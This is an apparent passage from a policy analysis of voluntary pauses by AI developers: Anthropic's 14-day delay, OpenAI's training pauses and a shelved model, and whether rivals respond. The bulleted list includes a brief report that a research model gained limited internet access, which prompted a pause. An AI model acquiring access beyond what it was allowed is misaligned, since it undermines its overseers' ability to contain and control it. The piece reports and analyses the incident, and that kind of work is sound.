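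The estimate does not count what Anthropic achieves with the extra time. If better security prevents someone from stealing its next model, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But a company acting alone mainly makes its own models safer and gives everyone else little extra time.

The 14-day wait also gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. It is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Amodei would accept if a law made his rivals match it. Some of the gap may reflect caution about a new procedure, but a gap is also what we would expect from a company that wants to hold back but fears doing so alone.

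OpenAI has held back several times:

- In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI describes this in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
- In late September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), its safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's alignment standards.

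OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably lost weeks of frontier sales by shelving the predecessor but remained a leading developer. This is some evidence against the fear that any company that stops will drop out of the leading group. However, all these delays were short, and a company might not recover as easily from a six-month delay.

No rival appears to have publicly linked a change in its own schedule to any of these delays. Anthropic's announcement came two months after OpenAI's pause, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since before that pause, so he may have been responding to the danger rather than to OpenAI's restraint. There is also no clear sign that competitors exploited the delays, though two weeks is hardly enough time to reorganize a training run, and Anthropic's delay was less than a week old in early December.

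Anthropic's delay will be the better test of whether rivals respond, because it is longer and no incident caused it. Judging their response would require knowing when they had planned to start their next training runs. Embedded evaluators could find out, but telling one company about another's plans could create the kind of exchange that antitrust law forbids. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing the comparison of planned and actual start dates only after the models had come out.
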